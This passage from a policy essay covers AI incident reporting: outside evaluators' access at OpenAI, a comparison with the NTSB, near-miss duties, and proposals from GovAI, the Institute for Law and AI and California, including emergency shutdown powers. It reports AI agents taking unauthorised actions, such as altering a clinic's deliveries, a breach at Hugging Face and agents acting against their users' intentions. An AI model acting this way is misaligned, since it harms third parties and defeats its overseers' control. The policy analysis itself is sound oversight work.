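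OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with four outside assessors improve on some of these terms. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI will still choose which employees Apollo can speak to. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

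### What the Safety Board can do that METR could not

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, investigates aircraft accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport, and it does not need an invitation to do so.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Safety Board after an air crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI invited them | Federal law requires an investigation |
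| Questions | Agreed with OpenAI | Chosen by the Board |
| Evidence | Whatever OpenAI supplied | The Board can inspect sites, copy records and issue subpoenas |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact | The Board decides, within legal limits on material such as trade secrets and cockpit recordings |
| Follow-up | Outside the scope | The Board tracks responses to its recommendations |

The Board still depends on the companies it investigates. Aircraft makers and airlines lend it engineers, because nobody else knows the equipment as well. They help to establish the facts but take no part in the Board's analysis, and it does not let them send lawyers or insurers. It also limits what they can publish while it works. In 2018 the Board removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash because the company had released information that investigators had not yet checked. (Tesla said it had chosen to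 leave.)

The Board cannot fine anyone or order a repair. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the Board sends it, and must give reasons if it refuses. In lawsuits for damages, courts cannot admit the Board's report on the cause, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. Companies can therefore help find the cause without the Board's conclusion being used against them in those lawsuits, and victims can still get the facts.

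An AI version of the Board could adopt these rules more easily than the Board's methods. Crash investigators have decades of experience with wreckage and flight recorders, while METR's researchers had to work out how to date individual actions in transcripts that recorded only when each run began and ended. A new agency would also compete with AI developers for staff. It could hire outside groups such as METR for the technical work and supply the legal powers they lack.

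### Near misses

Suppose a fault in a widely used model causes, on average, 50 near misses before it harms anyone. If five companies use the model equally, each will see about ten of them. A company that warned the others after its third near miss would probably give them time to act.

Few governments require operators to report near misses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues found no binding duty to do so in any of the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed. The laws of California, New York and Illinois cover a near miss only if it meets all the conditions of the deception clause, and reporting one to the federal agencies is voluntary.

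The EU's Code of Practice mostly leaves it to the provider to decide whether to report a near miss. A provider considers near misses when it judges whether its model's risks are still acceptable, and informs the AI Office if it concludes that its earlier assessment no longer holds. The AI Office can also learn of near misses from the background in a later report of a serious incident. So if the provider's staff have explained a near miss away, the AI Office may not learn of it until a serious incident occurs.

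However, a duty to report near misses would be hard to define. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, says that an agent can cause a control incident by breaking an implicit, unwritten policy, and that a foreseeable risk of such an incident is enough for a near miss. Applying this definition to the same logs, one careful company might file hundreds of reports and another none. The agencies have left a common severity score to future work.

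The volume of reports would also depend on the definition. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the number is probably above 80. A small office could read 80 reports in four months. But the companies had already screened these events, and a broad reporting duty would bring in many unscreened ones.

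Regulators could reduce both problems by asking who or what prevented the harm. They could require a separate report for each event that luck or an outsider stopped, such as when the supplier's clerk threw away the purchasing agent's message. They could also require a quarterly count of the attempts that the operator's own safeguards blocked. Editors of the AI Incident Database already make a similar distinction. Companies would still disagree about some cases, but it is easier to establish who stopped an event than what a model was trying to do.

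### Three sets of proposals

GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
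6. Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

GovAI observes that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation after an incident or make developers routinely share what they learn. A developer could therefore report an incident promptly to the AI Office, and its rivals could still repeat the mistake.

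In proposals published in July for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena would change what triggers a report. They want developers to report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, dangerous new capabilities and security failures. The theft of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. Because this standard is too vague for a statute, they would let an agency write detailed rules and revise them as some kinds of event became familiar. They would also give officials powers to investigate, since nobody can list in advance every question an incident will raise.

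California's recommendations are the most forceful. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered them in September, asking how the state could make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom presented it two days later, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

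The state would also license auditors and could withdraw their licences. Its officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, which is close to what the METR investigators had admitted in their footnote. An auditor assigned by the state would have less to lose by writing a harsh report.

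Under a California proposal that is not yet law, state officials could order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after every such order, identify lessons and update its guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators return on December 7, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

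The proposals differ most over speed and over who investigates. California would require a report within 48 hours. Arnold and Llerena would give developers longer for many events, possibly including one like the Hugging Face breach, and would let them send a simple notice first if a full report would distract the people containing the problem. The two are compatible if a 48-hour report can be as short as the purchasing company's email to its supplier. GovAI would base investigations on the seriousness of the event, while California's required inquiry would follow a shutdown order. The Hugging Face breach was over before OpenAI knew about it, so there might have been nothing left to shut down, and therefore no inquiry. GovAI's trigger is better suited to incidents discovered late.

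Arnold and Llerena pay more attention to where reports go after they are filed. They criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, because federal agencies are better placed to deal with national security threats. They also note that the EU's AI Act allows confidentiality agreements with other countries, so American officials could learn about some incidents from the EU.

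### Models and agents that the frontier laws miss

All three proposals build mainly on laws for the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risk also depends on how independently they act, where people use them and which tools they control. Developers of openly available models may also never learn what their models did, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines.

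Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a self-spreading program that adapts as it moves between devices. They consider this more worrying than the Hugging Face breach, but it was a research demonstration, whereas the breach harmed an uninvolved company. Most of the serious incidents disclosed in 2026 also involved models from large developers. This may partly be because large developers reviewed hundreds of millions of records after July, and nobody can do the same for models running on strangers' computers.

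Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the business that deploys an agent. If the purchasing company had licensed its model, it would have to report the change to the clinic's delivery, even though the developer might never have heard of it. This would give thousands of small businesses duties they might not understand. Legislators could limit the burden by requiring reports only for unauthorised access to someone else's system, whatever the size of the model, and by offering a short form. Matias and Zhang also recommend making reports cheaper to file. GovAI's recommendation on identifying agents would help too, because a victim that cannot trace an agent cannot notify its operator.

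### What the public databases count

Until such duties exist, researchers who want to compare incidents across the industry depend largely on public databases, which can miss many incidents because they include only what has been published. In May 2026, before the summer's disclosures, METR described 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports. METR could compile that list only because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to internal models and non-public information.

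Press coverage also affects which incidents enter the databases. An agent that breaks into a well-known company's systems makes news in several countries, while one that alters a small supplier's delivery dates probably does not. The databases are therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for estimating how often each kind of incident happens.

A rising count can mean more harm or better reporting, as Santoro's denominator problem implies. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

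tasks carried out × incidents per task × share of incidents made public

Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. Meanwhile, use of AI agents grows by half, and the share of incidents that becomes public rises from 10% to 15%. Those two changes alone would multiply the count by 2.25, to 225. Since the database recorded only 200, incidents per task must have fallen by about 11%. If the share made public had instead stayed at 10%, incidents per task would have risen by a third. A reader can't tell from the database which of these happened.

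The 2026 disclosures also show how dates can mislead. After July, developers searched old records and outside researchers searched public ones, and they found events going back to January, such as Anthropic's fourth incident. A chart by publication date would show a sudden increase in late summer, while a chart by occurrence date would spread the same events over the year and keep changing as people found more. When editors record both dates, readers can see how much of an increase comes from people looking harder.
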